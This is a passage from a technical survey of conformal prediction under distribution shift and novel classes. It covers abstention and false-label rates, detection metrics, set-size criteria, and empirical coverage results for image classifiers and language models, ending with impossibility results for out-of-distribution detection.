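The improved method of Siahkali and colleagues replaces the top label with a random one on calibration images where the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold. On mildly shifted CIFAR-100 images, its prediction sets averaged 15.2 labels and covered 93% of the images, while calibration with true labels gave sets that averaged 5.8 labels and covered 80%. When the researchers adjusted both methods to 80% coverage in a further test, each averaged 6.01 labels, because the two methods rank labels by the same score and differ only in where they put the threshold. A score based on softmax probabilities averaged 5.44 labels at the same coverage, and that difference comes from the score rather than the threshold.

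Abstention needs the same care. Coverage is always zero on novel classes, so the comparison has to fix coverage on familiar data instead. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, centred on 0 and 3, suppose that a novel class is centred on 6. The density method gives these results:

| α | Coverage, familiar | Empty sets, familiar | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.5% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.5% | 85% |
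| 0.2 | 80% | 16% | 96% |

All three rows use the same method. Raising α shrinks the accepted region around each class, so the classifier rejects more of both the outliers and the familiar inputs. If one paper tests a method at α = 0.2 and another tests a better method at α = 0.01, the worse method may appear to abstain better.

Giving methods the same coverage target does not quite make them comparable, because they can miss it by different amounts, as GPS and BCOPS did on the speech recordings. It is safer to measure coverage on held-out familiar data and plot γ against it for many values of α. A method is clearly better if its γ is higher at every level of coverage. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how low a coverage on familiar inputs the user can accept.

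### Estimating γ and FLR without labelled outliers

Measuring γ directly requires knowing which inputs are outliers, and a user with a fresh batch does not know this. Guan and Tibshirani showed how to estimate it by subtraction. Let N be the number of inputs in the batch and N₀ the number with empty sets. For each known class k, let π_k be its share of the batch and γ_k the share of its members that get empty sets. Then

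γ ≈ (N₀ − Σ N π_k γ_k) / (N (1 − Σ π_k)).

The numerator is the number of empty sets left after removing those expected from familiar inputs. The denominator is the number of outliers. For the FLR, the same subtraction is applied to inputs with at least one label:

FLR ≈ (N − N₀ − Σ N π_k (1 − γ_k)) / (N − N₀).

Suppose a batch of 1,000 photographs produces 78 empty sets. If 900 of the photographs show familiar animals, which get empty sets 2% of the time, they account for 18 of the empty sets. The other 60 belong to the 100 outliers, so γ is 60%. Of the 922 photographs that receive labels, 882 show familiar animals and 40 are outliers, which gives the same FLR as before, 4.3%.

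The 2% comes from labelled training data, but the class shares are harder to find. Guan and Tibshirani's procedure, MixEstimate, looks for a region around each known class that contains no outliers. By default, the region holds the most typical 80% of the class. Any batch input in such a region must then belong to a known class, which gives one equation per region.

With only dogs and cats as known classes, suppose that the dog region contains 80% of dogs and 5% of cats, and the cat region contains 80% of cats and 10% of dogs. If 42% of the batch falls in the dog region and 37% in the cat region, the shares d and c satisfy

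0.80d + 0.05c = 0.42 and 0.10d + 0.80c = 0.37.

Solving the equations gives 50% dogs and 40% cats, so the remaining 10% are outliers. The method makes the same assumption about the known classes as BCOPS, and it also requires the regions to differ enough for the equations to have a single solution.

The procedure's main weakness is its assumption that no outliers enter the regions. Suppose 20% of the penguins look so much like dogs that they fall in the dog region. The region then holds 44% of the batch, and the equations give an outlier share of 7.8% instead of 10%. With the same 78 empty sets, the estimated γ is 76% instead of 60%, and the estimated FLR is 2.0% instead of 4.3%. The procedure counts these penguins as dogs, although they are the ones most likely to get a wrong label, so its estimate is too optimistic when a user most needs it.

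In Guan and Tibshirani's own tests on handwritten digits, the estimates of γ were reasonably close to the actual values. On the network attacks, they chose α so that the estimated γ would be 95%, and the actual value was 97.3%. The network batch was very large, however. In a small batch with very few outliers, the estimate's denominator is close to zero, so a slight error in the class shares could change the estimate greatly.

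A user can also use the estimates to choose α, for instance by taking the smallest α that keeps the FLR below 10% or the smallest that raises γ to a required level.

### Detection scores and their corrections

Research on OOD detection mostly measures how well a detector separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, rather than abstention or set size. The detector scores each input for how unfamiliar it looks and flags those that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake. AUROC summarises the two rates over all thresholds. Another common measure is the false positive rate at the threshold that flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

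If a classifier flags an input by returning an empty set, γ on novel-class inputs is its true positive rate, and the share of familiar inputs with empty sets is its false positive rate. A set-valued classifier with a fixed α is therefore one point on the ROC curve. A high AUROC, the area under that curve, shows that a good threshold exists, but not that the classifier uses it. It also doesn't measure how many labels the classifier gives to inputs that aren't flagged.

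These figures also come from a limited number of test images. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, divided about 530,000 house-number photographs into 53 batches of 10,000. They used each batch in turn to set a threshold meant to flag 10% of familiar images, then measured the actual rate on the rest. The rates varied around 10% in line with theory, which predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points for batches of this size and about 0.9 points for batches of 1,000.

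*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) provides a correction for the measured false positive rate. An ordinary conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so it may not hold for a company's one expensive dataset. The correction raises the measured rate until, with probability 1 − δ, it is at least as high as the true rate at every threshold simultaneously. AUROC requires this stronger guarantee because it is calculated from all the thresholds.

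A standard inequality shows roughly how large the correction is. With δ = 0.01, the measured and true rates differ at every threshold by at most 1.6 percentage points for 10,000 familiar images and at most 5.1 points for 1,000. Adding this margin to each false positive rate moves the curve sideways and lowers the area under it by at most the margin.

Conformal AUROC is the area under the corrected curve. Novello and colleagues applied a tighter correction with δ = 0.01 to a standard benchmark, and it typically lowered AUROC by one to two points. For one detector, which compares an image with its nearest neighbours in the training data, AUROC fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. New methods often lead such benchmarks by only a fraction of a point, but the correction seldom changes the ranking because it lowers most methods' results by similar amounts. The correction is meant to give a cautious figure,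 for example for safety certification, and the corrected value is not necessarily closer to the truth.

The correction accounts only for chance variation in the familiar images, not for the choice of unfamiliar images, which can matter far more. One detector trained on CIFAR-100 scored 58.8% on unfamiliar images similar to the training data and 70.1% on less similar ones.

### Criteria that reward small sets

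On familiar data, researchers usually treat smaller sets as better. Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, observe that in most applications, methods are compared by error rate and average set size. This makes sense when coverage holds, because a larger set takes the user longer to go through without making the answer more reliable. But on unfamiliar inputs, a small set may reflect the classifier's overconfidence.

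*Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2016) defines ten criteria, including the four below. Lower values are better for all four. The table applies them to classifiers A and B from the start of this section.

| Criterion | Classifier A | Classifier B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of labels | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tie |
| Share of sets with more than one label | 50% | 0% | B |
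| Average number of labels beyond the first | 0.5 | 0 | B |
| Share of sets with at least one false label | 50% | 100% | A |

Two of the criteria favour the classifier that never abstains. Vovk and colleagues do value empty sets, because low credibility is a useful warning that an input is unusual. They prefer the method with more empty sets when two methods tie on either criterion. But this preference only breaks ties, and it doesn't help A, which scores worse than B on both criteria. The share of sets that contain a false label is a better measure for novel classes, where it equals 1 − γ. Han and colleagues used it in their tests of CSForest.

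Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, first released in 2025, aim for more singletons directly. They start from the problem of minimising

P(|C(x)| > 1) + λ × (average of |C(x)|)

while meeting the coverage target, and derive a nonconformity score from it. A very large λ gives the plain score, one minus the probability. With λ = 0, a second label costs as much as a thousand, so the method returns the top label if its probability is high enough and otherwise returns every label. The table shows their results for one network on ImageNet at 95% coverage.

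| Method | Average labels | More than one label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 2.27 | 46.6% |
| Singleton-optimised, chosen λ | 2.48 | 37.0% |
| Singletons only, λ = 0 | 249 | 24.9% |

For familiar photographs, this looks like a good trade-off, since about 10% more of them get a single label, while the sets contain 0.2 extra labels on average. With λ = 0, all the errors are in single-label sets, as in the two-class case, and about 7% of those sets are wrong.

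Producing more singletons is no benefit when the input belongs to a novel class, such as a penguin shown to a classifier that wasn't trained on penguins. The version with λ = 0 cannot abstain, and the first term of the objective counts a set with one wrong label as a success. Wang and colleagues found that empty sets were extremely rare in their tests and left them out of the tables. This is reasonable for ImageNet photographs of known classes, but for novel classes readers need the share of empty sets before any other figure.

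### Partial credit for sets

Utility scores combine correctness and size in one number. The simplest, discounted accuracy, gives a set a score of 1/|C(x)| if it contains the true label and 0 otherwise. Its main flaw is that it doesn't reward a classifier for expressing doubt instead of guessing. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) illustrates this with two doctors who must choose between two diagnoses. One guesses at random, the other always names both, and each averages 0.5. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) rewards caution by giving a correct two-label set a value between 0.65 and 0.8.

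Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, use a formula that covers these cases. A set of s labels that includes the true one earns

(θ + (1 − θ)/s) / s,

where θ expresses how much the user values caution.

| Correct set | θ = 1 | θ = 1.6 | θ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two labels | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
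| Three labels | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Six labels | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A user's θ can be found by asking which of two classifiers they prefer. Suppose one classifier gives the correct single label for 80% of inputs and is wrong on the rest. A more cautious one gives the correct single label for 65% and a pair containing the correct label for 20%. The two have equal utility at θ = 2, where such a pair is worth 0.75. A user who prefers the cautious classifier must have a θ above 2, and further comparisons narrow the range.

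These scores suit shifted inputs. For a photograph so blurred that all six animals are equally likely, a single-label guess scores one sixth on average, while the full list scores 0.25 at θ = 1.6. A penguin is not one of the six, so every answer scores zero, whether it is an empty set, "rabbit" or all six labels. Lopes de Souza and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that a user may prefer a larger wrong set to a smaller one because its size is a warning. They leave open whether wrong sets should score above zero. A score for mixed data would need a value for a correct refusal and a penalty for a small wrong set, much like the penalties in Chow's rule.

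Utility is more informative when reported with its components. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) reports utility along with coverage, the share and average size of sets with more than one label, and the share of correct singletons. Its experiments include noisy images.

### A minimum report

Reporting the full distribution of set sizes separately for familiar, shifted and novel-class inputs avoids most of these problems. The table gives an example for the six-animal classifier, with invented figures for 1,000 inputs of each kind. The number in brackets is how many of the sets contain the true label.

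| Inputs | Empty | 1 label | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20 | 800 (745) | 100 (90) | 40 (37) | 20 (19) | 10 (9) | 10 (10) |
| Shifted | 60 | 340 (190) | 180 (130) | 140 (115) | 110 (98) | 80 (77) | 90 (90) |
| Novel-class | 550 | 300 (0) | 80 (0) | 30 (0) | 20 (0) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) |

The other measures can be calculated from these counts. Coverage is 91% on familiar inputs and 70% on shifted ones, and γ is 55%. The average set size is 1.31 on familiar inputs, 2.50 on shifted ones and 0.74 on novel-class ones. Wrong sets of one or two labels make up 6.5% of familiar inputs, 20% of shifted ones and 38% of novel-class ones, so the low average size on novel-class inputs does not mean that the classifier handles them well. The FLR also depends on the mixture of inputs. It is 2.4% if 5% of inputs are novel-class and the rest are familiar.

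Researchers should also report α, the number of test images, and how they chose the unfamiliar inputs. With a thousand classes, they can group the larger set sizes, but empty sets and singletons need their own columns.

Results need a separate row for each source of unfamiliar inputs, because a good average can hide poor results on one source. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) tests classifiers on several unseen sources and reports how many reach 90% recall. On a collection of tissue images, its method had a minimum recall of 96% on the median source, but only 71% of sources reached 90%.

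## What ordinary prediction sets do on shifted data

When inputs shift but still belong to classes the classifier was trained on, a standard conformal classifier keeps its coverage only if its prediction sets grow enough to offset its lower accuracy. The threshold stays fixed, so nothing in the procedure forces them to grow. Several groups have tested this, mostly on photographs and with a 90% coverage target.

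### ImageNet classifiers on harder pictures

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated six image classifiers on half of ImageNet's validation images. They then used the same thresholds on four other collections:

- ImageNet-V2 has new photographs that its makers collected to match the originals as closely as possible.
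- ImageNet-C has the original photographs with artificial noise, blur, or changes in brightness or contrast, at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R has drawings, cartoons and other renderings of 200 of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-A has unaltered photographs from 200 classes, selected because a ResNet-50 network misclassifies them.

The table compares ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, with ViT-B, a more accurate vision transformer. Each cell gives coverage and the average number of labels. The brightness and contrast rows are averages over the five levels.

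| Test images | ResNet-50, plain | ResNet-50, APS | ViT-B, plain | ViT-B, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 89.9%, 2.05 | 89.9%, 9.06 | 90.0%, 1.19 | 90.0%, 4.64 |
| Brightness | 82.7%, 2.52 | 90.2%, 28.4 | 85.6%, 1.22 | 89.9%, 8.26 |
| Contrast | 51.2%, 2.66 | 87.8%, 178 | 68.2%, 1.04 | 91.3%, 82.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 50.4%, 3.37 | 71.0%, 26.6 | 58.1%, 0.95 | 83.6%, 27.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.9%, 3.08 | 20.3%, 16.1 | 48.6%, 1.20 | 80.3%, 16.4 |

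Kasa and Taylor conclude that coverage falls under shift even though the prediction sets grow. In their detailed results, however, with the plain score, ViT-B's sets got smaller on ImageNet-R and on the images with altered contrast. ImageNet-R has fewer classes, which might explain some of the decrease there, but the contrast images cover all 1,000 classes.

ViT-B's prediction sets on ImageNet-R contained 0.95 labels on average, so at least 5% of them were empty. The sets missed the true label for 42% of images and contained an average of 0.37 wrong labels per image, so at most 37% of images received a non-empty set of only wrong labels. These averages don't show how many of the misses beyond that 5% were empty sets and how many were small sets of wrong labels.

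ResNet-50 did worst on ImageNet-A, where it returned about three labels per photograph and 99% of them were wrong. Poor accuracy was certain because the photographs were chosen to be hard to classify, but the prediction sets could still have grown. Results in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) suggest how large they would need to be. Wu and colleagues calibrated a classifier built on ResNet-50 with images from ImageNet-A itself, for a coverage target of only 80%. Ordinary split conformal prediction then returned 123 labels on average, and its sets contained the correct label for 78% of the images.

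Coverage fell even at the mildest corruption. For ResNet-50 with the plain score, coverage was 80.8% at the lowest level of contrast change and 7.3% at the highest. For ViT-B, it fell from 85.3% to 28.0%.

Prediction sets can also grow substantially on shifted data and still be too small to meet their coverage target. In a test with a 99% target, ResNet-50's sets grew from 32 labels on familiar images to 51 on ImageNet-V2, but the share of sets missing the correct label still rose from 1% to 3%. Training the network to produce smaller sets reduced their size on both collections but barely changed coverage on ImageNet-V2.

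### Foundation models

Foundation models learn general features from very large datasets, and a small added layer can adapt them to a particular task. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them under shift with α = 0.1. The table gives coverage and average set size for one, DINOv2-B. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the ImageNet classes.

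| Test images | Plain | RAPS | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.0%, 1.36 | 90.0%, 1.67 | 90.0%, 7.50 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 87.9%, 1.38 | 88.1%, 1.74 | 89.2%, 9.47 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 88.4%, 1.35 | 89.3%, 1.91 | 90.4%, 10.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 86.7%, 1.31 | 87.9%, 1.94 | 91.0%, 7.49 |
| ImageNet-A | 64.6%, 1.63 | 73.4%, 3.55 | 89.7%, 25.3 |

APS kept coverage close to the target throughout, but its sets were much larger. The difference was greatest on ImageNet-A, where the convolutional model VICReg covered 53.1% of images with 8.4 labels under the plain score and 87.9% with 60 labels under APS.

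APS sets can also shrink on shifted data. With CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, they averaged 9.5 labels on ImageNet and 6.8 on ImageNet-V2, where coverage dropped to 86.4%.

The test was also easier than it looks, because Fillioux and colleagues adapted each model to a shifted collection before calibrating it on ordinary ImageNet and testing it on the shifted collection. A model tested on drawings had already learned from drawings. This probably explains part of the gap between DINOv2-B's 86.7% on ImageNet-R with the plain score and ViT-B's 58.1% in the earlier study.

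### Vision-language models without extra training

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, removed that advantage by using CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP without adapting them. These models compare an image with a short text for each class, so they can classify images without training on the task. The researchers calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs with α = 0.1.

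| Test images | CLIP, APS coverage | OpenCLIP, APS coverage | SigLIP, APS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

APS again did better than the plain score, which covered only 29% to 45% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-V2, CLIP's APS sets grew from 11.6 labels to 15.6, which was nearly enough to hold the target. APS does not hold its target reliably on ImageNet-A, where CLIP's sets covered 91.2% of the images in the study by Fillioux and colleagues but almost ten percentage points less here.

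Coverage on ImageNet-Sketch, 86% overall, also varied widely between classes. Between 10% and 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the sets for the worst class never contained the right label. If every class had true coverage of 90%, almost none would fall below 70% by chance with 50 drawings per class.

Sharma and Dutta trace the difference to accuracy. The prediction set contained the true label 97% to 99% of the time when a model's top label was right, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. Average coverage therefore looks acceptable as long as the model gets most drawings right, but coverage is far below that average for classes the model mostly gets wrong.

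A user could not have picked out those classes beforehand, because a class's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its coverage on drawings. Raising the coverage target helped little. With a 99.9% target, CLIP's sets averaged 453 labels, and the worst class still had only 31% coverage. Conf-OT, a correction that uses unlabelled drawings, brought average coverage back to 89% or 90% for all three models but left the worst class with zero coverage.

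### When calibration lowers coverage

Scemama and Kapusta (2023), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage*, asked whether coverage on shifted inputs is better with or without conformal calibration, whereas the comparison so far has been between familiar and shifted inputs.

Without calibration, the natural choice is a credible set. It lists labels from most to least probable and stops once their probabilities add up to more than 1 − α. If the probabilities are accurate, these sets reach the target. Scemama and Kapusta reason as follows:

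1. Build credible sets for the calibration images and measure their coverage.
2. If coverage is below the target, the model is overconfident. Calibration has to let in more labels, so the conformal sets are larger than the credible sets.
3. If coverage is above the target, the model is underconfident. Calibration removes labels until coverage is close to the target, so the conformal sets are smaller.
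4. The threshold stays the same for shifted images, so the sets for those images also tend to be larger or smaller than the credible sets. Larger sets have a better chance of including the true label.

Suppose two models classify a blurred photograph of one of the six animals, with α = 0.1. The table lists the probabilities in the order dog, fox, cat, rabbit, horse, squirrel. The APS sets use a random fraction of 0.5.

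| Model | Probabilities | Credible set | APS threshold | APS set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.92, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0 | Dog | 0.97 | Dog, fox |
| Underconfident | 0.19, 0.18, 0.17, 0.16, 0.16, 0.14 | All six | 0.60 | Dog, fox, cat |

If the photograph shows a fox, calibration adds the correct label to the overconfident model's set, but if it shows a rabbit, calibration removes the correct label from the underconfident model's set.

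For APS, this second effect follows from the definitions. Whenever the calibrated threshold is below 1 − α, every label APS keeps is also in the credible set, so calibration can't raise coverage on any data. With the plain score, the effect is only a tendency, because a plain-score set can include labels outside the credible set.

Bayesian neural networks average predictions over many plausible settings of the network's weights, which often flattens the probabilities. Scemama and Kapusta trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in five ways and calibrated each version on 1,000 images. The table gives the results on in-distribution CIFAR-10 images for α = 0.05. The last three rows use different approximations to the Bayesian average.

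| Training method | Credible set coverage | Labels, credible | Labels, plain | Labels, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 1.38 | 2.12 | 2.19 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 95% | 1.76 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 99% | 2.97 | 1.85 | 2.37 |
| Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99% | 2.82 | 1.80 | 2.25 |
| Laplace approximation | 99% | 4.96 | 2.06 | 2.66 |

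The ordinary network was overconfident, and the three Bayesian ones were underconfident. On corrupted versions of the images, the effects of calibration were in the predicted directions. Plain-score calibration removed about one label from the Monte Carlo network's sets and lowered their coverage by about 20 percentage points. It lowered the variational network's coverage by about ten points. Both networks were less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary network and the ensemble, but their sets still had better coverage without including every class.

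A second experiment used CT scans of 11 kinds of organ. The researchers trained and calibrated the networks on one viewing direction and tested them on another. Plain-score calibration lowered the Monte Carlo network's coverage on the new view by about 21 points. APS raised the ordinary network's coverage by about 10 points while adding only about 0.3 labels.

Scemama and Kapusta recommend considering Bayesian networks without conformal calibration when coverage on unfamiliar inputs is the priority. That gives up the coverage guarantee on familiar data, which may be unnecessary. A user could instead keep the guarantee and lower α, which would probably recover much of the lost coverage. At α = 0.01, the Monte Carlo network's calibrated plain-score sets averaged 3.02 labels on familiar images, slightly more than its credible sets at α = 0.05. Much of the apparent harm from calibration comes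 from lowering coverage on familiar images from 99% to the requested 95%.

### Images from other clinics

Medical images can shift between clinics that use different equipment or stain tissue differently. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* examines this kind of shift with five ResNet-34 networks trained to find tumours in CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue slides from five clinics. The networks were trained on three clinics, APS was calibrated with 1,000 images, and testing used the other two clinics.

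The networks were 97.6% accurate on images from the familiar clinics. The prediction sets met their coverage targets there and missed them at the new clinics. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored coverage. The paper plots coverage over a range of targets but doesn't report set sizes before and after the shift. With only two classes, a set that contains only the wrong class can grow only by including both.

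In the same study, coverage also missed its target when the researchers resampled the familiar test images to change the proportions of the two classes. This happens because coverage varies by class. In a separate test on seven skin conditions, coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma. Suppose coverage is 95% for moles and 80% for everything else. If two thirds of patients have moles, overall coverage is 90%. At a clinic where only one third do, it is 85%, even though the photographs of each condition look the same.

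*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports a larger test of changing mixtures, using 26 groups of images with three classes each. A vision transformer with the plain score was tested on 100 different mixtures of the groups. Standard conformal prediction fell below its 95% coverage target on a significant number of them.

### Language models with a fixed list of answers

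A language model acts as a classifier when it chooses among fixed options, as in a multiple-choice exam. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, using MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. When the calibration and test questions came from different subjects, standard conformal sets tended to be too narrow and miss their coverage target, especially when the subjects differed greatly.

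One remedy is to weight the calibration questions, but this can give a very unfamiliar question a set with every option. Lin and colleagues avoid this by replacing the new question's weight with a number that depends only on the calibration questions, by default the largest weight among them. Their sets had more reliable coverage than standard ones and stayed reasonably short. But every new question then gets the same threshold, so the weighting can't lengthen the set for one question that is much stranger than the rest.

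Predicting the next piece of text is also classification, with a very long list of labels. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that discards implausible labels and adjusts the probabilities before calibration. With a 90% target, it had these results when its settings moved from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, to WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

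| Calibration and test text | Coverage | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, tested on SQuAD | 89.7% | 4.3 |
| SQuAD, tested on WikiText-103 | 88.4% | 6.7 |
| WikiText-103, tested on WikiText-103 | 90.1% | 5.9 |

The sets grew by more than half and coverage barely fell, so this is one of the milder failures reported. Recalibration still gave smaller sets and better coverage, which suggests that the borrowed settings ranked the labels less well than the recalibrated ones. Because the method was designed for this task, the result is weak evidence of how plain conformal prediction would have done.

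Calibrating on the difficult data produces prediction sets large enough to reach the target coverage, but they may not be useful. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two language models, Qwen and Jais, on separate sets of medical questions in the two languages, with no shift between calibration and test questions. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in every setting. At a 90% target, however, Jais returned every answer option for 55% of the English questions and 67% of the Arabic ones, and Qwen did so for 25% and 40%.

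When Qwen's prediction set contained a single answer, that answer was correct about 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic, even though overall coverage was close to 90% in both languages. The English and Arabic questions were not translations of each other, so the gap may reflect difficulty as well as language. In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025), a benchmark of vision-language models, harder subjects led to larger sets, and there were small shortfalls in coverage on one demanding set of questions.

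### Which sets grow enough

Using one network on one kind of image makes it easier to separate the effect of the score from everything else. These are the results of Kasa and Taylor for ViT-B on images with altered contrast:

| Score | Labels, familiar | Labels, altered contrast | Coverage, altered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.19 | 1.04 | 68.2% |
| RAPS | 1.54 | 3.20 | 79.4% |
| APS | 4.64 | 82.5 | 91.3% |

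The prediction sets shrank with the plain score. They doubled in size with RAPS, which was too little, and grew 18-fold with APS, which was enough. All three scores used the same probabilities, so the differences come entirely from how each score turns flatter probabilities into a prediction set.

Accurate networks tend to have high cutoffs, which leave plain-score sets little room to grow. At a cutoff of 0.5, for example, a set can contain at most two labels. This may explain why plain-score sets grew by 30% for ResNet-50 on the same images but shrank for ViT-B. ViT-B still had better coverage because it was right more often.

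The RAPS penalty also limits how large the sets can grow. With the settings that Kasa and Taylor used for their transformers and a threshold of about 1, no set could exceed 12 labels. APS has no such limit and comes closest to the target coverage in nearly every comparison. But APS sets can grow only if the classifier's probabilities flatten, as the ImageNet-A results and CLIP's shrinking sets on ImageNet-V2 illustrate.

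Sets that grow enough to maintain coverage can also be too long to help users. A set of 83 labels is nearly as long as the sets that didn't help volunteers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. It may still serve as a warning if sets for familiar images are short, as ViT-B's were. Another transformer, DeiT-S, averaged 91 labels on familiar images and 144 on images with altered contrast. Its coverage on the altered images was 92.7%, but a user would have had trouble telling from the length of a set whether anything was wrong.

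How a model was trained seems to affect how visibly its prediction sets can grow on shifted data. Fillioux and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same design on ordinary ImageNet photographs. APS returned an average of 39 labels for the one trained only on labelled ImageNet images and 9.5 for CLIP, so CLIP's sets have more room to grow.

### Shifted images and new classes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from inputs whose true label was one the classifier could predict. The ImageNet variants keep ImageNet's classes, the new clinics have the same two kinds of tissue, and every correct continuation in the Wikipedia test was among the labels the method allowed. These tests therefore provide little evidence about novel classes, and the tests described earlier, which withheld classes, are a much smaller body of evidence.

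Models like CLIP change the problem slightly, because a user can add a class by typing its name. A penguin is a novel class only if nobody included "penguin" in the list. Adding names helps only with animals someone can anticipate.

The results on corrupted images are a poor guide to what would happen with the penguin. Reduced contrast tends to flatten the probabilities, which lengthens APS sets, but a sharp photograph of an unlisted animal may leave them peaked. ImageNet-A is probably the closer comparison, since its photographs are unaltered but misleading. ResNet-50's APS sets averaged 178 labels with 88% coverage on images with altered contrast, but only 16 labels with 20% coverage on ImageNet-A. The sets were much shorter on the collection where the classifier was wrong more often, though ImageNet-A's shorter list of classes may account for part of the difference in size.

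## What can and cannot be guaranteed on unfamiliar inputs

A method that guarantees coverage for each known class cannot also guarantee that it will abstain on every outlier. Suppose a method includes "dog" for at least a share 1 − α of dog photographs, and photographs of some new animal follow exactly the same distribution as photographs of dogs. The method has only the photograph to go on, so it includes "dog" equally often for both animals. An empty set leaves out "dog", so

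P(empty set | new animal) = P(empty set | dog) ≤ P("dog" left out | dog) ≤ α.

With α = 0.1, the method abstains on at most 10% of the new animals and gives the rest one or more labels, all of them wrong. The same limit holds if the outliers look like a mixture of several known classes. A better network, more training data or a batch of unlabelled outliers can't raise this limit, so it also applies to Guan and Tibshirani's BCOPS, which guarantees coverage for each known class.

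A method that guarantees only overall coverage can abstain more often, but it may do so by covering a known class less often. If the six animals are equally common and the target is 90% overall, a method could make all its permitted errors on dogs. It would leave out "dog" for 60% of dogs, and could then abstain on 60% of the lookalikes.

### Outliers that partly resemble a known class

Unfamiliar inputs rarely look exactly like a familiar class, but partial resemblance also limits how often the method can abstain. Suppose 30% of wolf photographs follow the same distribution as dog photographs, and the other 70% look like none of the six animals. With α = 0.1, at least 27% of the wolves get the label "dog", so the method can abstain on at most 73%.

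In the earlier example with two normal distributions, class B is centred on 3. The table gives the highest outlier abstention rate, γ, that any method can reach if it covers class B 95% of the time, even if its designer knows the exact outlier distribution.

| Centre of the outliers | Highest possible γ |
|---|---|
| 3 (same as class B) | 5% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 6 | 91% |
| 7 | 99% |

The density method's 85% for outliers centred on 6 was therefore fairly close to the limit.

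Whether two inputs resemble each other depends on what information the classifier uses. Wolves and dogs may differ in the full photographs but have nearly the same features once a network has reduced each photograph to a list of numbers. In that case, better features can improve abstention, but a better threshold cannot. The proof also doesn't require the wrong sets to be small. A method could return all six labels for every doglike photograph, but it would have to do the same for real dogs.

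### Detecting outliers from familiar data alone

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied more generally whether a program can learn to detect outliers from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best error rate its family of rules allows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. They proved that this is impossible when all possible combinations are considered.

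Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is the main reason a program trained only on familiar ones can't be guaranteed to get close to the lowest possible error rate. Suppose wolves look exactly like dogs, and the program has to accept dogs and reject wolves. If wolves make up 10% of the photographs it sees after training, the best rule accepts everything and is wrong 10% of the time. If they make up 90%, the best rule rejects everything and is also wrong 10% of the time. The program trains on the same photographs of dogs in both cases, so it has to use the same rule. Under any rule, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so they can't both be close to 10%.

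Given the share of outliers, the program can choose the better rule here. But Fang and colleagues' extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proved a similar impossibility for AUROC, which does not depend on that share. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and outliers are spread evenly either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2. In each case, some ranking has an AUROC of 75%. But an equal mix of the two kinds of outliers has the same distribution as the familiar inputs, so any single ranking averages 50% over the two cases, and a ranking that scores 75% on one kind must score 25% on the other.

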